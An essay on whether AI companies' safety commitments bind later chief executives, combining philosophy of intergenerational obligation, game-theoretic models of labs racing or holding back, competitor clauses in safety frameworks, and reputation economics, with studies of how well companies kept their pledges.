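Justice often requires a result but lets people choose how to reach it. Suppose it requires a laboratory to have competent outsiders test a model before release, and that a university, a government institute and a private firm could all do this well. If the laboratory has promised the work to the institute, the promise selects one of the options that justice permits. Justice alone would have allowed the laboratory to choose the university, so the promise isn't redundant, and keeping it isn't wrong.

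Many of the AI companies' promises include details that justice does not settle. Justice may require somebody independent to check Nvidia's controls, but it hardly requires a board committee to oversee the work. No theory of justice would require OpenAI to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment research when 18% or 22% would do about as well.

A defender of the dilemma could reply that advanced AI is so dangerous that even small differences in safety matter, so one option is nearly always best and justice requires it. But people rarely know which option that is. The university and the institute might each catch faults that the other would miss. If informed people can reasonably disagree about which tester is better, a later actor can't claim that justice forbids her to use the one her company promised to use.

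A promise can also matter when justice already requires the same act, because breaking it also wrongs the person it was made to. A lifeguard has to rescue a drowning boy whether or not he promised the boy's mother that he would watch her son. But if he promised and then wandered off, he has wronged her as well as the boy, and she can demand an explanation that a stranger on the beach can't.

### Madison's reply

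In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison thought Jefferson's idea was great but didn't think it would work as a general rule. He divided a society's acts into its constitution, laws with stipulations that the legislature can't revoke, and ordinary laws that it can repeal.

Madison thought that Jefferson's rule needed exceptions for irrevocable stipulations, in theory as well as in practice. Nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The living also receive improvements made by the dead, and by accepting them take on an obligation to carry out the wishes that came with them. Some debts also benefit people not yet born. A country that borrows to repel an invader spares many later generations the effects of conquest. Madison thought that the United States had perhaps taken on its existing debt mainly for posterity, and that 19 years might not be long enough to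 repay such debts. His condition was that the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced to them.

Suppose an institute spends two years building a secure test facility because a laboratory has promised to use it for ten. A chief executive who joins the laboratory in the third year can use a facility that the institute built for her company's models. By Madison's reasoning, she takes over the promise along with the benefit. But if her predecessor had sold ten years of access to the company's models and spent the money on entertainment, she could make the same complaint that Jefferson made about the loan from Genoa.

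Madison also predicted that if laws kept expiring, property would lose value as each expiry date approached, because most property rights depend on laws. People who wanted to renew the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. Industrious people would have less reason to work for distant rewards, while the shrewdest would profit from the uncertainty. A constitution that needed constant renewal might leave the country without a government for a time. A safety commitment that ended with each chief executive would have a similar defect, because the institute would be foolish to build for ten years if one resignation could cancel the arrangement.

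He saw no solution to these problems except the usual doctrine of tacit assent, under which people accept established laws unless they expressly dissent. Without it, he argued, even majority rule would fail. A majority may decide for everyone only because everyone has accepted majority rule, so without tacit assent each person would have to accept it expressly on coming of age.

Tacit assent explains why a safety framework stays in force under new management until the board amends it. But if a later actor's duty came only from her silence, she could end it by objecting. Madison needed his other argument, about benefits and the purposes of a debt, for commitments that the living can't end by objecting. The ten-year promise to the institute is more like those commitments than like the safety framework.

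Madison didn't reject Jefferson's principle entirely. He would have liked Congress to adopt it as a "salutary curb" on burdens that the living might unfairly leave to their successors, though he had little hope that it would.

### People who relied, and people who judge their own case

A company that drops its safety policy may be unjust to an engineer who took her job because of it, so the second half of the dilemma fails in her case. The promise is part of what makes dropping the policy unjust, so a later actor can't decide what justice requires without considering the promise.

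Defenders of the justice-only view can accept much of this. The engineer is a living person with a present interest, and her expectations were sensible. However, Wenar's limited principle applies only to unjust harm. If a promise creates no duty, it is unclear why she has suffered an injustice rather than bad luck, like losing a job when an employer closes. Defenders have to say that it is unjust to encourage people to count on you and then let them down, which is already a large part of the ordinary morality of promising. A new chief executive might reply that a predecessor did the encouraging, but that helps only if the company itself did not encourage anyone.

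The two sides still disagree about broken promises that harm nobody. Lambrecht contrasts the view that a person has a claim to redress only if a wrong injured her with the view that being wronged is enough. A person can wrong someone without injuring her, for example by looking through her phone without her ever finding out. A government that received a company's pledge but did not act on it may be in a similar position when the company drops the pledge. The government has no claim if redress requires an injury, but it may have one if a wrong is enough.

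People are also bad judges of what justice requires when they stand to gain from the answer. Waldron, who applies his thesis to Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, notes that most settlers and their supporters will not concede that they are acting unjustly. Jefferson distrusted the power of repeal partly because personal interests lead legislators astray, and such interests can also lead managers to find an old promise unjust. A chief executive who dislikes paying for an audit may sincerely come to believe that the money would do more good elsewhere. A definite promise leaves less room for this bias, because outsiders can check whether Nvidia has hired an auditor much more easily than they can judge whether it has acted justly.

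This is a good reason to follow earlier promises even if the justice-only view is true, but it doesn't show that promises are binding in themselves. The people who made them also had interests and may have promised whatever safeguards were cheapest for them. An impartial outsider would be a better judge than either the earlier or the later actor. Without one, a chief executive should set a promise aside as unjust only on clear evidence, and should be suspicious if all the evidence comes from people whose budgets would benefit.

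Some critics object that supersession rewards wrongdoers who keep what they took for long enough. Waldron answers that an injustice should be stopped or reversed at once, while it is still an injustice. But once circumstances have changed, he thinks it is wrong to deny people what justice now gives them in order to deter others. He compares this to hanging an innocent man to prevent worse crimes. The comparison is a strong objection to keeping a promise that one knows to be unjust. It is much weaker when nobody is sure what justice requires, as will often be the case with a new AI system, because keeping the promise may then wrong no one.

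### Supporting a just arrangement

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* suggests a position between the two sides. It distinguishes obligations, which people acquire through voluntary acts such as promising, from natural duties, which they have regardless of what they have done. One natural duty is to support just institutions. People must do their part in the just institutions that exist and apply to them, and must help to set up new ones if doing so places little burden on them. Waldron accepts a duty of this kind and adds that people should not obstruct efforts to settle conflicts justly.

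On this view, a later actor may have to uphold an arrangement her predecessors made, even though she inherits no obligation from them. Suppose all the leading laboratories send their models to one institute, which warns them about dangerous flaws it finds. A new chief executive should take part because the arrangement protects people fairly and wouldn't work well without her company. Her predecessor's promise explains why the arrangement exists, but her reason to support it is that it is just. Microsoft would have the same reason to take part, and so would a company founded next year, though neither had promised anything.

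A. John Simmons argued in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that if people have a duty to support just institutions, it is hard to see why they owe more to their own country's institutions than to equally just ones elsewhere. Waldron replied in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) that some institutions exist to do justice among particular people, such as the residents of a territory, and that these people have a special duty to go along with the institutions. An earlier promise can help show which companies belong to a testing scheme, even if it is not the source of their duty to go along with it.

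Whether the duty applies to Kress depends on whether the White House accord is an institution. The accord has no common auditor or testing method, so it looks more like several companies making similar promises. California's law on safety frameworks is a better candidate because it applies to large frontier developers whether or not they agree to it. The natural duty also gives the institute no special claim. If the laboratories found a better way to test their models, they would have a duty to support the new arrangement, whereas a company that had promised its models to the institute would still have to ask the institute to release it from that promise.

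### One promise in three situations

Suppose a laboratory's former chief executive promised a testing institute thirty days with every new model before release. Her successor now has to decide whether to keep that promise for the next model.

In the first case, the model may be able to help people make biological weapons, and only the institute can test it properly. Justice requires the test, so the successor should give the institute its thirty days whichever view is right. A defender of inherited obligations would add only that by refusing, the successor would wrong the institute as well as the people he put at risk.

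Now suppose that the model is less dangerous and a university could test it just as well. He prefers the university because he knows the people there. If he has inherited the promise, he must use the institute unless it releases him. On the justice-only view, he may choose the university, but if the institute has hired staff for the work, he should warn it in good time or cover its losses. The natural duty of justice gives him a reason to prefer the institute only if the institute is part of a wider arrangement that his departure would weaken. The views disagree here, but the public is equally safe either way, so the difference matters mainly to the institute.

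Finally, suppose criminals are using a flaw in the laboratory's current model to attack hospitals, and the new model fixes it. If he waits thirty days, patients may die. A defender of the justice-only view would tell him to release the model at once. So would someone who believes in inherited obligations, since those obligations are pro tanto and the risk to patients is a very good reason to override one. On that view, he should still ask the institute to agree if there is time, let it start testing immediately, and explain his decision afterward. A Rawlsian would also tell him to release the model, and to help set up a procedure for the next emergency.

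The views differ much more over small conflicts. If the new model would only save its users some time, releasing it early might serve people slightly better than waiting. On the justice-only view, he should release it if that would be even slightly more just than waiting. If he has inherited the promise, he needs a considerably better reason. An early release would also bring in an extra month's revenue, so he is badly placed to judge whether his reason is good enough.

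## What coordination between rivals adds

A laboratory that gives an institute thirty days to test its new model also gives its rivals thirty days to catch up. Whether it can wait without losing its lead depends partly on whether they will wait too, and their promises are some of the evidence it has. Those promises are weaker evidence if they lapse when the leaders who made them leave, because someone else may be running a rival by the time its promise matters. Even people who doubt that anyone inherits a moral duty therefore have a practical reason to want safety commitments to outlast the leaders who made them.

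### Two laboratories that would rather not race

In an assurance game, each side does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. Game theorists also call it the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together but are tempted to run off after a hare.

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to hold back a powerful model until its safeguards are ready. The numbers below show how much each laboratory would value each outcome, counting both profit and safety, with the first laboratory's number first.

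| | Second laboratory holds back | Second laboratory races |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First laboratory races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

What two rival laboratories both prefer most is that neither releases a dangerous model. But holding back alone is the worst outcome for either laboratory, because its rival then releases one anyway and takes the market.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p > 2 + p, so p has to be more than two-thirds. A laboratory that puts the chance at 60% should race, even though it would much prefer that neither did.

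Suppose the rival has promised to hold back. Its present leaders would keep the promise with probability 0.9, but there is a 0.4 chance that successors will replace them first, and the successors would keep it with probability s. The rival then holds back with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4s, or 0.54 + 0.4s. For this to reach two-thirds, s must be at least about 0.32.

If successors ignore the promise and race, s is zero and p is 0.54. Holding back is then worth 2.16 and racing 2.54, so the first laboratory races. If the successors are as reliable as the people they replaced, p is 0.9. Holding back is then worth 3.6 and racing 2.9, so the laboratory holds back. More honest leaders wouldn't solve the problem, because even if the present leaders were certain to keep their word, p would reach only 0.6 if their successors ignored it.

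A chance of about one in three that the successors will hold back is enough here. Some of that chance may come from successors who would hold back anyway because they fear the technology, so the belief that a company's promises pass to its later leaders only has to account for the rest.

The requirement is harder to meet with more rivals. Suppose that one company racing is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone, and that each rival independently holds back with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.73 with three rivals and 0.66 with four, and the second figure is just too low to meet the requirement. Each company that signed the White House accord had five fellow signatories, which would lower the chance to 0.59.

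Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that talk may not help much in games like this. A laboratory that secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it would promise to hold back whether or not it meant to. The rival learns something from the promise only if breaking it would harm the laboratory, or if the laboratory's leaders feel bound by their word. When leaders may change, their successors must also face that harm or feel bound by the promise.

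### When racing alone pays best

If the payoff for racing while the rival holds back rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. Racing brings 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Even a laboratory that is certain its rival will hold back now has reason to race, so promises to hold back fail unless breaking them brings a penalty.

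Suppose a company loses 2 if it races while its rival keeps its promise, perhaps because customers trust it less. Racing alone then yields 3 again, so the laboratories are back in the assurance game, and s must again reach 0.32. But the loss deters racing only if it falls on whoever is in charge at the time. If the public forgives a new chief executive for dropping a promise she didn't make, she loses nothing by racing, and s falls toward zero. Rivals can foresee this, so they have less reason to rely on the promise even while her predecessor is still in office.

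A sense of duty also matters more in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game, where a successor who trusts her rival will keep the old promise out of self-interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, she would have to keep it against her self-interest, so a leader who thinks she has inherited an obligation may act differently from one who doesn't.

### Which game AI developers are in

Whether rivals would pause depends heavily on how large a prize the winner would get and how bad it would be to lose control of an AI model. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that analyses a race between two sides. The preprint also accounts for the gap between the sides' capabilities and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these values, both sides pause, both race, or the leader pauses while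 the laggard races. In the remaining case, an assurance game that the preprint calls "Trust", both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will take advantage. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for an agreement that both sides would rationally keep.

Leaders disagree about these values. A leader who expects an unsafe model to cause a catastrophe sees little to gain from racing alone, while one who thinks, as Trump put it, "Whoever wins AI, wins" sees much to gain. A change of chief executive can therefore turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the new one is as honest as the last. If one laboratory would race whatever its rivals did, a rival that knew this should race too.

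Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, or better coordination as a key goal of safety frameworks. He thinks that meeting the strictest safeguards in the old policy might have required Anthropic to pause for years. That might be worthwhile if the rest of the industry could be relied on to pause too, but he finds this implausible. He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade others to follow, because the evidence may remain too weak for a long time to show that the risks are high, and people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He leaves open the possibility that pausing alone as a warning could one day be the best option.

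Part of his argument is consistent with an assurance game in which p is very low. Someone who favours coordination could reply that promises and inspections are meant to raise p. But if at least one capable developer will race whatever anyone promises, making the careful companies' promises more durable will achieve little.

His own chief executive, Amodei, has since put more weight on coordination, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports a similar concern from OpenAI, which complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

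Aumann's point applies to these statements, since a company that meant to race would also want its rivals to slow down. The delays that companies have accepted are better evidence. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed a model in November. Neither waited for rivals to promise the same. Holding back alone for a few weeks therefore seems to be worth more than the zero the table gives it. But a pause of several years could let a rival build a decisive lead. Developers may well be in an assurance game, or one where cooperation is even easier, over short delays and in a prisoner's dilemma over long ones.

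Amodei (2026) thinks companies can also change the payoffs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company attracts staff and customers through responsible practices and its competitors copy them. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. If this raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1 in the assurance game, a laboratory would need only a 50% chance that its rival would hold back for holding back to be as good as racing. If the value rose to 2, holding back would never be worse than racing.

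Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the story about recruits but objects that Anthropic pulls its competitors into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. The effect on recruitment is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, but it is harder to believe that it would make up for losing the lead.

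### How competitor clauses can lower standards

A company that fears being left behind can adopt a competitor clause, as Anthropic did in October 2024, to make its restraint conditional on that of its rivals. In an assurance game this is a sensible precaution, because it spares the company the worst outcome, which is holding back alone, and gives a rival that values mutual restraint a reason to keep holding back too.

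*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 compared their own models' risks with those of competitors' models. Anthropic was one of them, though it has since rewritten its policy. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI promises to acknowledge any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer.

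Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept a provision for adjusting a model's security when the model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

Under Meta's safety framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario, so if a rival released an equally dangerous model first, Meta's might never count as critical. Microsoft and Amazon make vaguer comparisons. Microsoft considers what its model adds to the tools people already have, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether its model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Companies revise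 these documents often, so some of the wording may have changed.

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. All three are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could not yet say whether even its own model had definitely crossed the threshold for stronger protections. Safeguards are hard to compare because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can protect equally well. The added risk is hard to estimate because some risks grow with the number of users, and people might combine two models to do harm that neither could do alone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may cut its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

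They warn that standards could fall suddenly if one company's defection triggers several clauses at once. Standards could also fall too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows its new model to be 5% riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases, the risk would have risen by 63%, although no single step looked large.

OpenAI's commitment to stay more protective than the other developer would prevent this if OpenAI could measure the other's safeguards accurately. But two companies with the same commitment could still weaken their safeguards if each underestimated the other's by 10% and settled just above its estimate. Protection that started at 100 would fall to about 90, then 81, 73 and 66, while each company believed it was the more careful one.

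A new chief executive inherits these clauses along with the commitments they qualify. If she drops a safeguard, she may also allow other companies to drop theirs, including companies whose leaders haven't changed. Whether she keeps her predecessor's promises therefore matters to people who have never dealt with her company.

### The pledges to slow down

Amodei's September essay, which links to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, proposed three steps. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic could do this alone, and committed to it immediately. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged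 that some agreements between companies would raise legal problems and need government support. According to The New Indian Express, he wanted an antitrust waiver, since competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

OpenAI was the one competitor to match the pledge. Altman said that he agreed with Amodei and that the company would also bring in evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, so the companies had publicly agreed that they should slow down, but not by how much.

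Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within about a month. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have still given evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

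Even imperfect access helps with the problem of assurance. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An evaluator working inside the company may be able to tell the difference. Evaluators also make a change of leadership less worrying for rivals, because a successor who wanted to abandon a commitment in secret would have to deceive them or make them leave, and people would notice if they left. But the evaluators can't make her keep the commitment, so their presence raises s only if she minds being caught.

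In November, Anthropic took the more expensive step of postponing pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions) and to protect its weights better. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement on 30 November that the delay was not a response to any security incident. An Associated Press story published by WPXI adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

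The company's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety-related teams, and more than a hundred other employees are following them. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reports. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Associated Press story also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress now would have taken roughly twelve weeks at the previous year's pace.

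Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company listed less than two weeks earlier, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any company that holds back alone.

Early reports mention no rival that matched the delay. OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. It asks laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI promised to publish its own figures. This could give rivals some of the information they lack. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,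 has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI had already paused some of its work in September, and a few days is little time to answer a rival's announcement, so it would be unfair to conclude that it chose to race. The two companies have each held back for their own reasons and at different times. This is less than coordination, but it gives each company some evidence that the other is willing to give something up.

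A company may be willing to do much more if others must do it too. In another announcement, Anthropic said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve later ones. According to Diario TI, Amodei proposed legislation that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The rules cover slightly different cases, but the proposed wait is several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted alone. Amodei also said that only law could ensure widespread compliance, which is consistent with the view that longer delays are a prisoner's dilemma.

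The delay leaves a future chief executive of Anthropic very little to uphold, because it was a decision about one model and will end once pretraining starts. The 14-day wait is a standing rule, but Anthropic calls it experimental. A rival deciding in 2028 whether to hold back would learn more from a rule that Anthropic's later leaders would have to justify abandoning than from six weeks of restraint by its current leaders.

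### When a rival has already broken its promise

Suppose a laboratory and its rival both promised to hold back, and the rival has now released its model. In a game played only once, p is zero. Holding back brings the laboratory nothing and racing brings it 2, so coordination gives a new chief executive a reason to break her predecessor's promise and no reason to keep it.

But developers release models repeatedly, which can change the answer. The laboratory gives up 2 now by holding back once more. If this persuades the rival to return to restraint, the laboratory gets 4 instead of 2 on each later release. If restraint would then last for five releases, holding back is worthwhile if the chance of persuading the rival is more than 20%. If the next release will settle who wins, there are no later gains to justify holding back.

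The number of rivals matters too. If one of five rivals has broken its promise and the others are still holding back, the laboratory's own breach could trigger their competitor clauses. The laboratory may do better to wait while the others press the defector to stop, provided that one defector can't ruin things for everybody. It should also confirm that the rival has broken its promise, since the rival may have safeguards that outsiders can't see.

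Some safeguards are worth having whatever rivals do. A company that protects its model weights from theft protects its own business, and it can also prevent further harm even if a rival's model has already been stolen. The argument for racing applies mainly to delays, because the disadvantage of a delay depends on how far rivals advance in the meantime.

When a company makes a promise to a government, an employee or the public, the recipient can release it from that promise, but a rival can't do so by breaking its own. For example, a company that promised the public an outside audit can't cancel it merely because a competitor has dismissed its auditor, unless it made the promise on the condition that the competitor kept its auditor.

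## What reputation adds, and what the record shows

A chief executive who breaks her predecessor's promise may lose the trust of customers, regulators and rivals, which gives her a selfish reason to keep the promise. But she has no such reason if people forgive her because she didn't make the promise, or if she will leave before the loss of trust harms her. Economists have studied similar problems in ordinary firms, where owners and managers often benefit from a reputation that somebody else earned.

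### How a name outlives the people who earned it

David Kreps, in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), imagined a firm whose owners each run it for a single period. Customers have to trust an owner before they see what he delivers, and he would make more by cheating them. He has no future in the business, but he has a reason to be honest because he can sell the firm's name when he retires. Customers deal with the firm only as long as nobody has cheated under that name, so an owner who cheats loses the good price he could have sold it for.

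This works only while people expect it to. If buyers of the firm thought customers would soon stop caring about its history, they would pay nothing for its name, and the present owner might as well cheat.

Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999) models a market in which customers can't see when a firm changes hands. Owners always trade names in this market, and there is no stable outcome in which only good owners buy good names. A trusted name is therefore imperfect evidence about its current holder. But in Tadelis's *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an owner who bought his reputation still loses money if he damages it.

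Other economists doubt that trade in names does much good. Filipovich (2002), in *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard*, found that such trade does not improve the quality of what firms sell and can make matters worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found that successful firms capture the full value of their reputation when they sell it, but earn less from good performance before the sale. If people value early income more than late income, everyone ends up worse off.

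Most chief executives are employees and can't sell the company's name. Crémer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed how people with short careers can still cooperate in an organisation that goes on without end. For example, a firm might employ everyone for two years, with one junior and one senior at any time. The junior does the hard work and the senior shares in the results. The junior accepts this because he will be the senior next year, and his own junior will work for him only if he has done his part. Crémer found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, added that people can sustain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement this way if their tenures, and the periods in which they overlap, are long enough.

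In an AI company, a chief executive close to retirement works with directors and deputies who expect to stay. They have a reason to resist breaking a promise because they would face the consequences. Kress was Nvidia's chief financial officer before she replaced Huang, so she worked with him and with many of the people who will stay after she leaves. An outsider brought in to run a company after a mass resignation would have no such ties.

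### A leader with two years left

Suppose that breaking a safety commitment would gain a company 3 now, perhaps by bringing a release forward. The company's reputation is worth 1 a year, starting next year, and the breach would destroy it. A leader who will retire in two years and cares only about those years would lose at most 2, so she breaks the commitment.

An owner who can sell the business, or leave it to her children, cares about all the future benefits. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of 1 a year forever is worth 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 today. She keeps the commitment, because breaking it would mean she would give up 10 to gain 3. The table applies the same discount rate to some other cases.

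| Who decides | Loss from a breach that gains 3 | Keeps the commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with two years left | 1.7 | No |
| Leader with four years left | 3.2 | Yes |
| Owner who can pass on the whole stream | 10 | Yes |
| The same owner, if the public forgives the company after three years | 2.5 | No |
| The same owner, if there is a one in four chance that anyone finds out | 2.5 | No |

Tadelis's *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2001) starts from the observation that career concerns stop motivating people as they approach retirement. A company can partly correct this by paying the retiring leader in shares that she may not sell until after she leaves. When she goes, the remaining stream will still be worth 10, or about 8.3 in today's money. She will keep the commitment if she cares about those later years just over 15% as much as her own. But the shares help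 only if investors expect the breach to cost the company something. If they would welcome the early release, her shares give her another reason to break the commitment.

Ministers don't hold shares, but they usually belong to a political party. In *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, Alesina and Spear treat a party as a series of candidates with short careers, whose interests can conflict with those of their successors. They suggest that transfers between generations of party members can reduce this conflict. For instance, a party might give honours or influence to former ministers who kept the party in good standing.

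### Whether people blame the leader or the organisation

The owner in the example loses 10 because the public holds the breach against the company. If people blamed only the chief executive, the board could dismiss her and start again with a clean record.

Loans to governments offer a long historical test of reputation, since they often outlast the ministers who took them out. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of such lending, found that lenders charged unproven governments higher rates and lowered them as the governments repaid. In his account, the record belongs mainly to the state, although lenders may revise their opinion when people with different preferences take power. But other changes usually accompany a new government, so history rarely shows how much of a reputation belonged to the leader.

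In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth used an experiment to separate a leader's reputation from a country's. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 American online workers to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, and whether its present leader had been in charge at the time. They also varied how much control the leader had over foreign policy and which side was stronger. Each participant then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

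Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 80% if it had stood firm before and 35% if it had backed down. When the leader had complete control of foreign policy, A's past conduct shifted estimates by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 if a new one had taken over, so more than half the effect remained after a change of leader. The part of the effect that depended on having the same leader was one and a half times as large when the leader had complete control as when he had very little.

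The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2015 with a detailed story about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, in which participants could draw on opinions they already held. A record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. Keeping the same leader added 11 percentage points to the effect if he was influential and 5 if he wasn't. Across both studies, the leader's part of the reputation was about half the size of the country's.

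If companies' reputations divide in the same way, about two-thirds of the damage from a breach would remain after the board replaced the person responsible. The owner in the example would still lose 6.7, more than the 3 she gained. This is only a rough guide, because the participants were members of the public judging whether countries would stand firm in a crisis. Investors or regulators may judge a company's promises differently.

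A new leader's own conduct matters too. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* describes another survey experiment, in which a state's existing reputation consistently affected how people judged its new leader, in combination with what the leader then said and did. If the same is true of companies, people initially judged Kress by Nvidia's record and will now also judge her by what she does about the auditor.

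Renshon and colleagues argue that reputation attaches most to whoever has the most influence over a decision. So when a company changes leaders, outsiders have more reason to reconsider its promises if its founder decided nearly everything himself than if a board committee and a published procedure control releases. A chief executive who wants people to believe her promises after she leaves should give up some of her discretion over them.

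### Whether companies did what they promised

Reputation could make later leaders keep old promises in these ways, but the evidence on whether it has done so at AI companies is mixed.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and looked for the answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

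The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Nvidia scored 50%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the September signatories averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier group had more time to publish evidence, but both groups had over 15 months. They suspect that the commitments suited the earlier group's business better.

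The gap is between six large developers and everyone else. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed in July and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37%, below the September average. Large, closely watched companies may have more reputation to protect, but they also have more staff to write reports and more models to report on.

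Companies did best where publicity helps them. All sixteen described what their models can do, which is also a way of selling them. At least ten had published nothing that earned them a point for protecting model weights. (The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.)

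One would expect this if companies cared mainly about being seen to comply. But a company may have good security and say little about it, since details could help thieves. Beyond the public reporting they had promised, the companies had not agreed to publish proof that they were keeping the commitments. A low score therefore means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, and the company may still have done what it promised.

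### Whether the promises are firm enough to break

Reputation also works badly if nobody can tell what would count as a breach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the texts of twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For example, a company scores higher if it states how much risk it will accept, and if it writes that it "will" do something rather than that it "may".

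Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%, and Nvidia scored 16%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but a company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would score 51%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting provisions that others already have. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored well for having a board committee explicitly responsible for AI risk. Most of the other frameworks leave it unclear who, besides the executives, could hold a new chief executive to the policy.

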